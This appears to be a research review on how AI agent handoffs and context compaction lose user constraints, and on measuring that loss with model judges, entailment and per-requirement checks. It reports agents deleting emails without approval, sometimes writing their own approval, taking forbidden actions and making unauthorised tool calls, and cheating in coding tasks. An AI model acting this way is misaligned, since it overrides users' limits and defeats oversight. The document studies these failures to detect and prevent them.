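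Judges can be inconsistent in ways that rerunning them doesn't reveal. When Hassell and colleagues reordered the scoring criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 15.9% of its chat verdicts, compared with 4.0% on reruns, and one answer's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0 out of 10. In Dev and colleagues' small tests, changes to spacing and indentation gave the lowest average accuracy on two of three benchmarks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that, on one part of its test, a longer prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors from 23 to 76 but lowered Claude Sonnet 5's from 46 to 40. A team that changes its prompt or judge therefore has to remeasure the error rates.

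Voting over repeated runs reduces a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. Suppose a judge catches 60% of damaged handoffs. If each damaged handoff has a 60% chance of being caught on each independent run, a majority vote of three runs catches 64.8%. If the judge catches the same 60% every time, the vote still catches 60%. In Fox and colleagues' test, omissions were still hard to detect even with eight calls.

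### Agreement with people

Defenders of model judges reply that people make mistakes too, and that judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. There is evidence for this. Dev and colleagues cite results on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where strong judges such as GPT-4 came close to expert agreement about which answer was better. GPT-4.1 also ranked translation systems well at WMT25. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, so human review is a weak standard in some settings.

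But the physicians in that study caught omissions about as often as other errors, while Fox and colleagues' judges did much worse on omissions. If a judge and a person are wrong about equally often, but on different kinds of error, replacing one with the other changes which damaged handoffs go undetected.

Overall agreement with people is also a poor measure of a judge when damage is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 handoffs are damaged, and two people independently catch 80% of those and wrongly flag 5% of the faithful ones. They agree with each other on about 89% of handoffs. A judge that passes everything catches no damage, yet it agrees with each person on about 91%.

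Chehbouni and colleagues add that human ratings are often a weak standard. Researchers define criteria such as fluency differently or not at all, and model judges may be given different definitions and scales than the human raters were. In the summarisation benchmark SummEval, people compared five summaries at once, rating each from 1 to 5, while later studies had judges score summaries singly or in pairs, sometimes from 1 to 100. A high correlation with human ratings therefore doesn't show that the judge measured the intended quality. Tests of handoffs can partly avoid this problem by planting errors, because the correct answer is then known without relying on a rater's opinion.

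Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had models take the qualifying exam for a Polish procurement tribunal and found that model judges' assessments often diverged from those of the official examiners. This is only weak evidence about handoffs, because grading a legal judgment is much more open-ended than looking for a missing approval. *UDHRBench* (2026) reports reasonably high agreement between model judges and human labels on whether answers respect human rights, but an overall agreement rate doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes more often. Three of its four judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable answers, and the fourth, ChatGPT, did the reverse.

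A written standard can make judgments of importance more consistent. Fox and colleagues asked two frontier models how much each detail in a consultation mattered, and the models' agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two models with a written rubric reached 0.66, although the models and items were not the same as in the first comparison. A judge of handoffs needs similar guidance because it must decide which omissions matter to the receiver.

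### When judges share the same mistakes

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 20% of damaged handoffs and their errors are independent, all three miss the same handoff only 0.8% of the time. If they tend to miss the same handoffs, that figure could be as high as 20%.

In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) warn that models may share training data and preferences, and cite evidence that models of the same family tend to vote alike. On five benchmarks, the majority verdict of panels of 5 to 17 judges was wrong on 19% to 37% of items.

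The same concern applies when one model both writes and checks a handoff. If it left out the rule about email because it rated the rule as unimportant, it may also rate the omission as acceptable when judging the handoff. Planted-error tests can't reveal this because researchers choose the errors. A better test would collect the sender's own omissions and compare how often judges from the same model family and from other families catch them. Direct evidence of this kind is scarce, so using a judge from another family is a sensible but unproven precaution.

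Ba and colleagues also estimate which individual verdicts are likely to be wrong, without using correct answers. They measure how uncertain the panel's preference is, how far each judge departs from what the others predict, and how much verdicts change when the order of the answers or the rubric changes. They convert each signal to a percentile between 0 and 1, and combine the percentiles $z_U$, $z_C$ and $z_S$ into a risk score:

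$$\text{risk} = 1 - \left[(1-z_U)(1-z_C)(1-z_S)\right]^{1/3}.$$

Percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a risk of about 0.71, which is higher than their mean of 0.63. One strong warning sign therefore counts for more than it would in a plain average.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the panel was wrong on 23.0% of items but on only 6.2% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMBar, which tests instruction following, keeping only the lowest-risk half reduced the error rate less, from 37.1% to 23.8%. The score can help decide which handoffs a person should read, but a low score doesn't show that a verdict is right, because judges that all miss the same kind of error may agree confidently under every version of the prompt.

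### Correcting an estimated loss rate

A team that knows how often its judge errs can correct its estimate of how many handoffs are damaged. Let *p* be the share of damaged handoffs, *c* the share of those that the judge catches, *f* its false-alarm rate and *q* the share of all handoffs it flags. Flags come from both damaged and faithful handoffs, so

$$q = pc + (1-p)f, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{c-f}.$$

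Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a judge flags 12% of all handoffs, including 60% of the damaged ones and 5% of the faithful ones. Then *p*, the estimated share of handoffs that are damaged, is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.60 − 0.05), or 12.7%.

The flagged and corrected rates are close here only because the judge's errors nearly cancel. In 1,000 handoffs, about 127 are damaged. The judge catches 76 of them, misses 51 and wrongly flags 44 faithful ones. The correction gives the team a more accurate total, but it can't show which of the 880 handoffs the judge passed are damaged, or which of the 120 it flagged are faithful.

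The corrected rate depends on accurate estimates of *c* and *f*. Suppose the 5% false-alarm rate comes from 5 flags on 100 faithful handoffs that people checked. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 11%, and over that range alone the corrected damage rate falls from about 17% to about 2%. The uncertainty is greater when a judge flags damaged and faithful handoffs at similar rates. When Fox and colleagues' judge gave eight yes-or-no verdicts on support and completeness, it flagged 42.3% of notes with omissions and 32.1% of verified ones. The correction divides by that 10.2-point difference, so a one-point change in the flagged rate moves the estimate by about ten points.

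The checked sample must also contain the same kinds of damage as real handoffs. Suppose a team plants only reversals and finds that its judge catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of undamaged handoffs. If the judge flags 12% of real handoffs, the formula gives a damage rate of 7.8%. But if the real damage consists of omissions, of which the judge catches only 25%, the true rate is 35%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for when human labels are scarce. It estimates *p*, *c* and *f* together from a small set labelled by people and a much larger set with only the judge's verdicts, while keeping *c* and *f* within ranges that the human labels make plausible. This lowered the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A second version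 groups items by the judge's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group, which lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. A team evaluating handoffs could instead group them by length or type of constraint, if people label enough examples in every group.

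## Experiments that measured what agent handoffs lose

Most of the evidence so far comes from translations or from errors that researchers planted. In three studies from August 2026, language models wrote the handoffs themselves, and the researchers measured which constraints disappeared or weakened. Each study checked the text of the handoffs and also let another model act on them, so the two kinds of test can be compared.

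### Facts that outlast their rules

For *Facts Without Rules*, Wang and colleagues wrote 36 short scenarios from fields such as scheduling, HR and medical administration. Each contains a conversation with facts the next agent needs, a private fact it doesn't need, and rules about who may learn what. For example, a coordinator may need to know that someone is unavailable, but not that they have an appointment with an immigration lawyer.

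A model then turned the conversation into a handoff. In the main test, each model wrote 180 handoffs in five formats, including free text and a template with headings. In a stress test, each handoff had to stay within 40 or 25 words. The judge, GPT-5.5 Thinking, was given a list of each scenario's facts and rules and rated how well the handoff kept each one, using the scale described earlier, from 1 for preserved to 0 for absent. The average rating for facts and the average rating for rules are the two survival scores.

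| Model writing the handoff | Rules, free text | Rules, 25 words | Facts, free text | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.976 | 0.690 | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.993 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.939 | 0.557 | 1.000 | 0.977 |

According to the abstract, rule survival fell from about 0.80 to 0.57. These figures match DeepSeek's results most closely; the other two models started higher and fell further. With 25 words, the models left out 25% to 39% of the rules entirely, but none of the facts.

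Some rules were much more fragile than others. Restrictions on who may receive a fact scored about 0.81 under the 25-word limit for both GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek. Remarks like "Alex told me this privately" scored 0.29 for GPT-5-mini and 0.08 for DeepSeek, perhaps because they only imply a rule.

The conversations averaged only 29 words. GPT-5-mini's free-text handoffs were about three times as long as their sources, and even its 25-word handoffs were more than half as long as the sources. Mild shortening was therefore enough to lose many rules. Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement on 493 scenarios from PrivacyLens, a dataset of agent records that other researchers built. Rule survival was 0.47 in free text and 0.28 in a shortened version, while fact survival was 0.99 and 0.95.

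Across the 180 handoffs from the main test, the scores for facts and rules were almost uncorrelated (−0.04 for GPT-5-mini and 0.09 for DeepSeek). This is partly because nearly every handoff kept its facts, so the fact scores varied little. A check on facts alone would therefore pass almost every handoff, including the 26 DeepSeek handoffs that scored above 0.9 for facts and below 0.7 for rules.

To check the judge, two of the authors labelled 100 items without knowing which format they came from. The judge's accuracy against their labels was 0.92, and Cohen's kappa was 0.74. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

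$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.69, as we would expect if most items were preserved. All 100 items came from the main test, where losses were uncommon. The check therefore provides less evidence about the judge's accuracy on the 25-word handoffs, which lost the most.

### Why a score for the whole text could stay high

Suppose a longer brief contains 19 facts for every usage rule, and a whole-text score is simply the average survival of all 20 items. With DeepSeek's figures, the score would be

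$$0.95 \times 0.993 + 0.05 \times 0.781 = 0.982$$

in free text and

$$0.95 \times 0.972 + 0.05 \times 0.580 = 0.952$$

with 25 words. The score falls by only 0.03, and two thirds of that comes from the slight loss of facts. A handoff that kept all 19 facts and lost the rule would score 0.95, while one that kept the rule and lost two minor facts would score 0.90. A threshold between those scores would pass the first handoff and flag the second.

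This is an inference, since Wang and colleagues did not compute a whole-text score. Their scenarios would be a poor test of it because they contain 72 rules and only 37 facts. An embedding also isn't an average of survival ratings, although pooling similarly gives a short rule little weight in a long text.

Task results show the same problem with averages. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 92.76 when it continued other agents' work from structured handoffs, but it met every criterion in only 52.1% of the tasks. When Kimi took over the work, structured handoffs lowered the mean score by 3.33 points but increased the number of tasks that met every criterion by 67. If one of the criteria is a prohibition, a developer who relies on the mean can choose the wrong handoff format.

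### Constraints that compaction removes

*Lost in Context Compaction*, by a different Wang and colleagues, studied longer histories. The team wrote 15 constraints, such as an instruction to draft emails but never send them. They inserted one constraint at a time at the start of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then ran a compactor, a program that shortens the history. On average, 17% of the constraints survived.

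That average covers eight compactors and three kinds of history, and the results vary widely. The table shows five of the compactors. One of the two prompts is only a request for a useful summary, while the other includes a heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

| Compactor | Agent with tools | Research agent | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
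| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with constraints heading | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with constraints heading | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini worked on longer histories (about 220,000 tokens), so its rows are not directly comparable with the others. Two of the eight compactors don't write summaries and kept almost nothing. Without them, the average rises to about 23%.

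The chat results may also be too pessimistic. Wang and colleagues built each 100,000-token chat history by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics. A model could easily assume that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied, even though the inserted text began with "For the rest of this session". But the 100,000-token research histories were single sessions, and the compactors tested on them also lost most of the constraints. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues.

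Retention was much higher with shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens for the agent with tools. Constraints near the end of the history usually survived more often than those at the start.

Salle and colleagues found losses with larger models as well. Their coding tasks began with three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. The first summary dropped an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth dropped 1.93. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although the prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a dropped rule rarely reappears. The rise from the first summary to the tenth may also partly come from the mix of models, if those that drop more rules also summarize more often.

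*Lost in Context Compaction* used GPT-5.4 to score retention. The model read one constraint and one summary, then answered yes or no to whether a reader could still recover the constraint as an instruction for the session. A paraphrase counted, but a vague mention of the same theme did not. This task is easier than the open-ended search for omissions in clinical notes, which judges did badly, because the judge is given the constraint to look for.

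One person then labelled 50 summaries, 25 that GPT-5.4 had marked yes and 25 that it had marked no, without seeing its verdicts, and agreed with it on all 50. This is encouraging, but the sample is so small that a judge that was wrong on 5% of its no verdicts would still get 25 out of 25 right more than a quarter of the time. On 1,985 summaries, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed 98.5% of the time.

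### Testing what the next model does

A behavioural probe gives the next model a situation in which the constraint matters and records what it does. In this study, a typical probe asks the model to email Sarah that the user will be late. The model can show a draft or send the email immediately, but the constraint requires it to wait for the user's approval.

Some models would choose the draft anyway, so the raw share of compliant answers can mislead. Wang and colleagues therefore measured compliance with four different contexts. These are the results for the agent with tools, using gpt-oss-120b and the prompt with the constraints heading:

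| What the next model reads | Compliant answers |
|---|---|
| Full history, constraint never inserted | 46.1% |
| Full history with the constraint | 65.1% |
| Summary of the history with the constraint | 60.7% |
| Summary with the constraint added at the end | 98.4% |

If $c_{\text{none}}$, $c_{\text{sum}}$ and $c_{\text{added}}$ are the compliance rates in the first, third and fourth rows, then

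$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{sum}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{added}} - c_{\text{none}}} = \frac{60.7 - 46.1}{98.4 - 46.1} \approx 0.28.$$

A value of 1 means that the summary guides behaviour as well as a fresh reminder of the constraint would, and 0 means that behaviour is the same as if the constraint had never been given.

The full history contains the constraint word for word but scores only 0.36 on the same formula. Even with nothing removed, the model often failed to apply a rule from 100,000 tokens earlier. A team that tested only behaviour would see compliance fall from 65.1% to 60.7% and might conclude that compaction does little harm, even though the retention judge found that nearly two thirds of the constraints were gone.

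Choosing between two written answers is also easier than acting correctly. For six of the constraints, the researchers gave the model real tool definitions and let it respond freely. It complied in 31.8% of cases after compaction, compared with 27.8% when no one had stated the constraint and 99.7% when the constraint came after the summary. These figures exclude responses that the judge, GPT-5.4, couldn't classify.

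### The inbox test in detail

The inbox test, modelled on the deletion of Summer Yue's emails, shows how text and behaviour relate within single sessions. An agent had to review 460 emails and suggest deletions, but not act until told to. When its context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. A scripted user then wrote "Keep going" or similar, but never approved a deletion.

The 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued with five different phrases, so they are not 100 independent tests. The reported counts divide the 30 sessions with deletions after compaction, and the 70 without, like this:

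| | Agent deleted email | Agent deleted nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Summary had lost the constraint | 28 | 47 |
| Summary had kept the constraint | 2 | 23 |

A perfect check of the text would flag the 75 sessions in which the agent lost the instruction to wait. The agent deleted email in 28 of them, but the other 47 were not safe either, because the instruction was still missing. The check would also miss two sessions in which the agent had the instruction and deleted email anyway.

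Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In some of those 13, the agent wrote its own approval, or asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Preserving a constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that the receiving agent will obey it.

### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues also tried storing the constraints separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and looked for instructions that would still apply several turns later, even to an unrelated question. It added these to a list, which the software attached to the end of every summary.

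The list kept between 90.3% and 95.1% of the inserted constraints, depending on the kind of history. Average compliance after compaction rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Telling the compactors to preserve every constraint helped much less. On the chat histories, that instruction raised retention from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B. The list probably works better because the model reads one message at a time, before the constraint is buried in the history, and because later compactions can't rewrite the list.

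The method had the most trouble extracting constraints on actions, such as waiting for approval, at 88.2% on average. The small model takes constraints only from user messages, so it would miss a rule that the agent found in a policy document. A retention score also doesn't penalise a list for including instructions that the user meant for only one task, and a receiver that keeps following them could fail to do what the user wants on later tasks.

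### Mentioned but no longer binding

A handoff can mention a constraint without making it binding. One handoff, for example, called the vendor summary's missing approval a formality. To make a constraint binding, the handoff must make clear that the receiver may not act until the condition is met.

Sun and colleagues built their study around this difference. Each of their invented office tasks contains a blocker, such as a missing security approval. A reviewer with full information identifies the blocker, a model writes a handoff, and another model, the executor, chooses an action based on the handoff without seeing the full policy. The main test has 1,296 runs with six model configurations. The reviewer had identified the blocker correctly in every run, so later failures can't be due to the reviewer overlooking it.

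The researchers counted a handoff as deactivated if it had weakened or lost the blocker. They varied the pressure on the model that wrote it:

| Condition | Handoffs deactivated | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker copied directly | 0% | 0% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of shortening | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Shortening with fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
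| Blocker absorbed into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated claims that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Similar past case cited | 38.3% | 24.2% |

More damage to a handoff's text doesn't necessarily lead to more harm by the agent that receives it. Repeated shortening deactivated more handoffs than passing on responsibility did, but led to about half as many forbidden actions. A vague summary may leave the executor unsure what to do, whereas one that presents approval as someone else's responsibility gives it a reason to go ahead.

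The conditions deliberately put pressure on the writer, so these rates don't estimate how often working agents damage handoffs. The rates also vary widely between models. One version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro deactivated 70.4% of its handoffs across all conditions, while GPT-5.4 without reasoning deactivated 2.9% in a smaller validation test.

One experiment used repaired handoffs to test which part of a blocker makes executors stop. Without repair, executors took the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Mentioning the missing prerequisite, such as a security approval, lowered this only to 73.4%, while adding an explicit stop label lowered it to zero. However, the executors were instructed to respect explicit blockers and treat caveats as non-blocking, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed those instructions. A more cautious executor might have stopped after reading about the missing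 approval.

*Facts Without Rules* tested weak wording without that instruction. The researchers gave the receiving model a private fact with one of five kinds of rule attached, then counted how many of 48 outputs revealed it:

| Rule attached to the private fact | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
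| Statement that it is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| "Do not disclose" it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A polite request worked almost as well as an order, as long as it named the action to avoid. This suggests that "you should preferably not email customers" could be less dangerous than "take care when communicating with customers", although both are weaker than the original instruction. The counts come from software that matched known phrases. A model judge that also recognised paraphrases found more leaks, but the same sharp drop between the second and third rows.

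The results also allow a rough test of the four-level scale, which scores a weakened rule at 0.35. If protection is 0 without a rule and 1 with a direct order, "use discretion" scored 0.21 with GPT-5-mini, 0.39 with DeepSeek and 0.50 with Qwen. So 0.35 is a reasonable average here, but no fixed value can be right for every receiver.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) describes a similar loss in agents' long-term memory. When software condensed the memories, it could keep a claim but drop the information about its source that determined how the agent was allowed to use it. Agents then made tool calls that no one had authorised. Recording the source's authority separately restored much of the agents' ability to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses.

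### Safe actions from damaged handoffs

Sun and colleagues then ran each of 64 handoffs, nearly all damaged, through two executor set-ups, for 128 runs per condition. In some conditions they changed only the executor's prompt, and in another they repaired the handoffs.

| Change | Handoffs still damaged | Executor recognised the blocker | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 7.0% | 85.2% |
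| Prompt to check for visible authorisation | 95.3% | 77.3% | 1.6% |
| Prompt that strictly requires authorisation | 95.3% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Blocker fully restored in the handoff | 0% | 99.2% | 0% |

With the milder prompt, only two of the 128 runs ended in a forbidden action, so nearly all the handoffs would pass a test of behaviour alone. But the same handoff text would still be dangerous if a different agent read it later or a developer removed the extra prompt. The prompt may be enough for a team that only needs to prevent one particular action.

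The measure of damage relies partly on labels that the writing model supplied about its own handoff and partly on software that searches for expected words. Sun and colleagues therefore checked it by asking five models from different developers to judge 240 handoffs. The judges saw the task, a description of the original blocker and the handoff, but not the earlier labels, the experimental condition or the executor's action.

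By majority vote, the judges found the blocker deactivated in 1 of 62 handoffs from groups that should have preserved it, and in 161 of 178 from groups with damage or partial repairs. Pairs of judges agreed on 94.8% of verdicts about whether the blocker still restricted action, and kappa across the panel was 0.887. The majority verdict matched the original measure in 93.2% of cases.

The judges agreed much less with the original measure about whether the handoff still named who could give approval (Dana, in the refund instruction). They agreed with one another on 92.7% of these verdicts, but their majority matched the original measure on only 65.3%. The study's figures for lost approvers are therefore less reliable than its overall deactivation rates.

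The panel provides good evidence that other models can recognise the same difference between the groups. However, all five models could share a mistake, and no people rated these handoffs. The researchers also used the original labels to select the 240 cases, so clear examples may be more common in the sample than in the full set.

### What each kind of test misses

Checking the handoff text can show which constraints are missing before anyone acts. But the check requires a list of the constraints in advance, which the researchers in all three studies had. It also can't show whether the receiver will obey the constraints that were passed on.

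A behavioural test can detect the loss of a rule only if the receiving agent has a chance to break it. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must prepare to undo a failed software release without touching the live system. The dangerous tool becomes available only after a trial run fails. The agent took the same first two steps whether the constraint was intact or degraded, and its behaviour differed only on the third, so a test that stopped after two steps would have found no difference.

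Behaviour can appear to improve as handoffs get worse. In *Facts Without Rules*, chains of three handoffs with incomplete memory lost many more rules by the last step, and the rule survival score fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini. But leaks did not rise steadily, because later agents sometimes lost the private fact as well as the rule, so they could not reveal it.

The receiver may also behave differently even when the message has lost nothing. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues had one model take over a conversation from another, with the earlier turns still available. On a test of instruction following, this changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points compared with using one model throughout. To attribute a failure to the handoff message, researchers have to test the same receiver with the original instruction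 and with the message, then compare the results.

Some agents in Salle and colleagues' coding tasks began breaking the rules against cheating before the first compaction, so a rule lost in compaction can't explain why they started. The researchers suggest that the cheating may instead explain the lost rule, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

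### The comparison that is missing

None of the three August studies scored its handoffs with embedding similarity or a learned metric. *Lost in Context Compaction* uses embeddings only to find similar conversations, which it joins into long histories. The evidence that cosine similarity would miss these losses therefore comes mainly from sentence pairs and the rewrites in Frias's audit.

Studies that score drift between agents measure something broader than loss of intent. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents turn a technical report into advertising copy over three steps, and GPT-5 gives a single score for how far the meaning has drifted. Advertising copy is supposed to omit most of a technical report, so a high score could reflect a lost safety warning or ordinary copywriting. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) tracks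 conversations between two models using cosine distance, Jaccard distance, a BLEU-based measure and a coherence measure. These can show whether the messages become more alike, but not whether a particular constraint has survived.

A brief literature search found no study that scored the same agent handoffs with embedding similarity, a learned metric and human raters. One may exist, but without it we don't know how many of the lost constraints in these experiments each kind of score would have caught, or how many faithful handoffs it would have wrongly flagged.

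A comparison of automatic metrics with human labels could start from the scores that *Facts Without Rules* has released for all 2,465 of its PrivacyLens handoffs. Adding cosine and MetricX scores should take little work. Human labels would take more, since the two Wang papers checked their retention judges on only 100 items and 50 summaries. Raters would also need to mark which handoffs are faithful despite using very different words, so that the comparison counts false alarms as well as misses.

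## Checking each requirement separately

A handoff can still get a high overall score when it is missing one requirement. An evaluator can instead list the source's requirements and test each one separately, against either the text of the handoff or the decision the receiver is about to carry out. A failed test then shows exactly what to repair. However, these tests can't detect the loss of a requirement that was left off the list.

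### The refund instruction as a list

The refund instruction contains three requirements:

1. Refund every order under $50 in the March batch.
2. Refund no order of $50 or more.
3. Send customers no email before Dana approves the wording.

| Copy | 1. Small orders | 2. No larger orders | 3. No email before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| "Not" removed | Kept | Kept | Reversed |
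| Sentence omitted | Kept | Kept | Missing |
| "Must" weakened | Kept | Kept | Weakened |
| Amount changed | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| Approval changed | Kept | Kept | Changed (Dana only has to be told) |

Each damaged copy fails exactly one item, and the faithful rewording passes all three. Length affects this check less than it affects a similarity score, because a brief that omits the third item still fails that item even if it is 600 words long. A developer can also leave the third item out of the check when the receiver has no access to email.

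The second requirement is easy to overlook because the instruction only implies it. If the list left it out, the copy with the $500 limit would pass, since an agent that refunds every order under $500 also refunds every order under $50.

### Entailment works in one direction at a time

An entailment model tests whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. Early metrics for summaries used the document as the premise. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2022), in *SummaC*, split both texts into sentences and scored every pair. With document sentences $d_i$, summary sentences $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and an entailment score *E*, their simpler version computes

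$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_i E(d_i, s_j).$$

Each summary sentence gets credit for its best support in the document. This catches invented claims, but an omitted sentence isn't there to be scored. To find lost requirements, the handoff has to be the premise and each requirement $r_k$ a hypothesis. Taking the lowest result instead of the average keeps one lost rule from disappearing among the others:

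$$\min_k \max_j E(h_j, r_k),$$

where $h_j$ are the sentences of the handoff. By strict logic, the refund copies come out like this:

| Copy | Does the original imply the handoff? | Does the handoff imply the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | Yes | Yes |
| "Not" removed | No | No |
| Sentence omitted | Yes | No |
| "Must" weakened | Yes | No |
| Amount changed | No | Yes |
| Approval changed | Yes | No |

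Checking in the direction used for summaries passes three of the five damaged copies. The last copy is one of the three because Dana can't approve wording without knowing about it, so a ban until Dana approves is also a ban until Dana knows. Checking in the opposite direction misses only the changed amount. Requiring a "yes" in both directions catches all five, but it would also flag a handoff that adds useful context.

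Real entailment models learn from labelled sentence pairs and don't follow strict logic this closely. *SummaC* reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on its benchmark of summaries. Laban and colleagues attributed earlier failures to feeding whole documents to models trained on single sentences. The entailment model that failed on new data in Frias's audit had also read whole texts, so its failure doesn't show whether checking one requirement at a time would work better. Splitting a handoff into sentences can also break up a requirement. If the handoff says "Do not email customers. This applies until Dana approves the wording", neither sentence alone implies the full requirement.

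Recent evidence on entailment models for agent handoffs is thin. The larger tests of requirement checking from 2026 use general language models instead.

### Questions answered from both texts

Another early approach was to generate questions from one text and answer them from the other. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) did this in both directions, using questions from the source to find omissions and questions from the summary to find additions. Because a summary should omit most of its source, a trained model gave more weight to source questions that a good summary would answer.

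| Question | Answer from the original | Damaged copy | Answer from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which orders should the agent refund? | Those under $50 | Amount changed | Those under $500 |
| What has to happen before the agent emails customers? | Dana approves the wording | Approval changed | Dana is told of the wording |
| What has to happen before the agent emails customers? | Dana approves the wording | Sentence omitted | No answer |
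| May the agent email customers before Dana approves? | No | "Must" weakened | Preferably not |
| May the agent email customers before Dana approves? | No | "Not" removed | Yes |

Software still has to compare the answers, but they are short, so a changed amount makes up most of the text it compares. The result depends on which questions are asked. For example, "Who is involved in approving the wording?" could get the answer "Dana" from both the original and the copy that only requires Dana to be told, so the comparison would miss the change.

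The closest recent experiment is the behavioural probe in the compaction study. Wang and colleagues wrote its questions by hand, so it doesn't test whether a model can generate good ones. Models often broke rules that were still in the full history, so a wrong answer may be the answering model's mistake rather than a sign that the text lost information. This should be less of a problem for questions about what the text says than for questions about what to do next.

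### One yes-or-no question per requirement

An evaluator can also ask a model judge about the requirement directly, as in "Does this handoff forbid emailing customers until Dana approves the wording?" The judge then doesn't have to do an open-ended search for omissions, the task at which judges of clinical notes failed.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 such questions about whether an agent's research report or the record of its coding session meets one requirement, and people labelled the correct answers. The best judge of reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the best judge of coding sessions, GPT-5.4, had 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding sessions against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate as people. The reports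 averaged 7,100 tokens and the sessions 49,400, far longer than most handoffs.

The judges made two main kinds of error. Some accepted partial evidence as full compliance. In a handoff, this could mean accepting "check the wording with Dana" when the requirement was to get Dana's approval. Others added conditions that weren't in the requirement, such as particular wording.

Different judges also made fairly different mistakes. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the average overlap between two judges' errors was 16.1% for reports and 20.6% for coding sessions. If overlap means the errors both judges made as a percentage of the errors either made, independent mistakes at these error rates would overlap by only about 4% and 7%. Adding a second judge from another developer should therefore help, though less than it would if the judges' errors were independent.

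Checking several requirements in one call is cheaper but can lower accuracy. With four or five requirements per call, all six models that Peng and colleagues tested did worse on coding sessions, often by more than ten points. On research reports the changes were small, with some scores rising and others falling.

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models judge answers to complex instructions better when asked about each requirement separately or about the whole list in one call. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 82.2% with separate questions and 70.4% with the whole list, and Qwen2.5-32B had 77.4% and 69.9%. This test favours separate questions, because it included only requirements on which four judges disagreed when given the whole list. The coding results are better evidence, and suggest that separate questions matter most when the text is long and the evidence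 is scattered. For a short brief, a single call may be almost as accurate.

Separate questions create another problem, which is that false alarms add up. If a judge wrongly fails a kept requirement with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance that a faithful handoff with *n* requirements gets at least one flag is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

| False alarms per question | 3 requirements | 6 requirements | 20 requirements |
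|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 64% |
| 1% | 3% | 6% | 18% |

A judge that is right 95% of the time on single questions would wrongly flag at least one rule in most faithful summaries of a session with 20 rules. Some evidence suggests that judges err toward false alarms. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three model judges agreed with human experts on 89–98% of the requirements that the experts considered violated, but were stricter than the experts overall. Asking the judge to quote the words that support its verdict would at least let a person dismiss a false alarm quickly.

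### Conditions that code can check

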